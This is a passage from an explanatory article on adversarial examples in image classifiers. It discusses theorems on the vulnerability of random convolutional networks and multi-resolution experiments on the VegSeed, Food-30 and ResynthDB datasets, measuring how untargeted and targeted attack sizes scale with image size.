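Other theorems concern particular kinds of classifier. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest change that fools a linear classifier to have the same effect. Later work showed that fully connected ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples near almost any fixed input x, however the images are distributed. These examples lie at an ℓ2 distance of around ‖x‖/√d from x, where ‖x‖ is the length of x.

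*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) extended this to convolutional networks. The networks have two classes, and the sign of a single output decides the label. With probability at least 0.95 over the random weights, one gradient step flips the sign, with a step length that doesn't grow with d. When most input values are not close to zero, that length is of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible.

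A slightly simpler version of the proof follows the gradient continuously and combines three facts. The output at x has absolute value at most a constant a, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C. Along a path of that length, the output falls by at least 2C/3 per unit of distance, or 4a/3 in total, so it crosses zero. The hard part is showing that random convolutional layers don't stretch any input too much, which keeps the gradient nearly constant.

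The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layer widths that don't increase much and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. It doesn't specify the constant in the distance, so it gives no budget to compare with 0.5. It also covers only untrained networks, whose labels mean nothing. Training could find weights without this weakness, so the theorem doesn't show that vulnerability is inevitable. But the theorem and the growth of gradients with image size both suggest that ordinary training starts from vulnerable networks.

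### The same pictures at several resolutions

Comparing MNIST with ImageNet can't isolate the effect of dimension, because the pictures differ in much more than size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore took three datasets and shrank the pictures in each to several resolutions. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 images from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each one.

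They first measured localisation. For each class, they drew the smallest box around its images with sides along the directions in which the images vary independently, then computed λ = −ln(volume)/d. The class therefore fits in a volume of exp(−λd), so λ corresponds to *a*. The table gives the average λ over classes.

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
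| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

Classes became more localised as resolution rose, even relative to a box around the whole dataset. On VegSeed, the difference between the average class's λ and the whole dataset's λ grew from 0.37 to 0.60.

With these values, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information about realistic attacks. On VegSeed, it stays below zero until the root-mean-square change reaches about 50% of the full brightness range for 32 × 32 images and 96% for 96 × 96 images, changes large enough for an adversary to replace the picture.

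The values of λ are rough. A box fitted to images in 27,648 dimensions has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. The originals numbered only from 300 to about 4,400 per class, so the researchers rotated, cropped and filtered them to make at least 30,000 per class. With so few images per dimension, the narrow sides of the box fit those images too closely, and a new photograph of the same class could fall outside it. For independent, normally distributed data, this effect would raise λ by only about 0.4 between the smallest and largest sizes, compared with a rise of 2.1 on VegSeed. The altered copies are not independent, so the true distortion could be larger.

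The attack experiments tested 192 networks on images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. The networks covered four designs, each trained ordinarily and with each of three defences. The table gives the root-mean-square change, in brightness steps, that was enough to fool the most robust network at each image size on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
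|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Attacks became easier at every step, by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7 overall. The concentration theorems predict this trend, but their proofs rely on classes staying spread out as dimension grows, and these classes became more localised. Either something else produces the trend, or the theorems' conclusion holds for reasons other than those in their proofs. Localisation doesn't settle whether a robust classifier exists, because nobody has shown that the classes are far enough apart.

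The size of the effect also differs from the prediction. If U stayed bounded, the total ℓ2 length of the change needed to fool a classifier would stay constant, and the change per value would fall by a factor of 6.25 from the smallest images to the largest. If the larger images were merely enlarged copies of the smaller ones, fooling the best possible classifier would take the same change per value at both sizes. The most robust networks fall between these cases. On Food-30, the ℓ2 length needed rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, so the larger images would have been harder to attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget.

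Adversarial training may account for part of the trend. The attack used in it took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If 0.01 is the ℓ2 length of each step, as is usual, the attack could move an image by at most 2 at any resolution. The networks for larger pictures would then have trained against smaller changes per pixel. Undefended networks showed the trend too, so adversarial training can't be the whole explanation. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, the change per value fell by a factor of 11.5, more than even the concentration theorems predict. The task itself may change with resolution on that dataset, because traces of an image generator may lie mostly in fine detail that shrinking removes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

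### The extra cost of choosing the label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extended the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to targeted attacks. The chosen label's region may fill much less than half the cube, so the adversary first needs extra distance to expand that region to half the cube. If the region fills at least a share V of the cube, an extra ℓ2 distance of √(ln(1/V)/π) is enough. This is 0.86 for a tenth of the cube and 1.48 for a thousandth. The extra distance doesn't grow with image size, so the extra change per pixel shrinks towards zero as images get larger.

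The proof again requires classes that are not too localised. It also requires every label to cover a fixed share of the cube at all image sizes. The researchers consider this reasonable for an accurate classifier with a fixed number of classes, but a network can be accurate on photographs without meeting this requirement, because each label's share depends almost entirely on how the network labels static, which makes up nearly all of the cube.

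In the experiments, targeted attacks needed between 1.5 and 2 times the change of untargeted ones, averaged over target classes:

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| Food-30 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| ResynthDB | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |

For the hardest target class, the ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.8 on VegSeed and from 2.3 to 2.1 on Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell from 2.5 to 1.8 at 128 × 128, but returned to 2.5 at 400 × 400. The researchers attribute the irregular ResynthDB results to numerical fluctuations, because the changes there are extremely small.

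They also report that the absolute gap in mean squared change shrank as resolution increased, which it did in every case except the hardest ResynthDB target between 256 × 256 and 400 × 400. The shrinking gap is weaker evidence than the ratios, because both kinds of attack needed less change per pixel on larger images. Measured as total ℓ2 length, the average gap on Food-30 grew from about 1.7 to 3.2.
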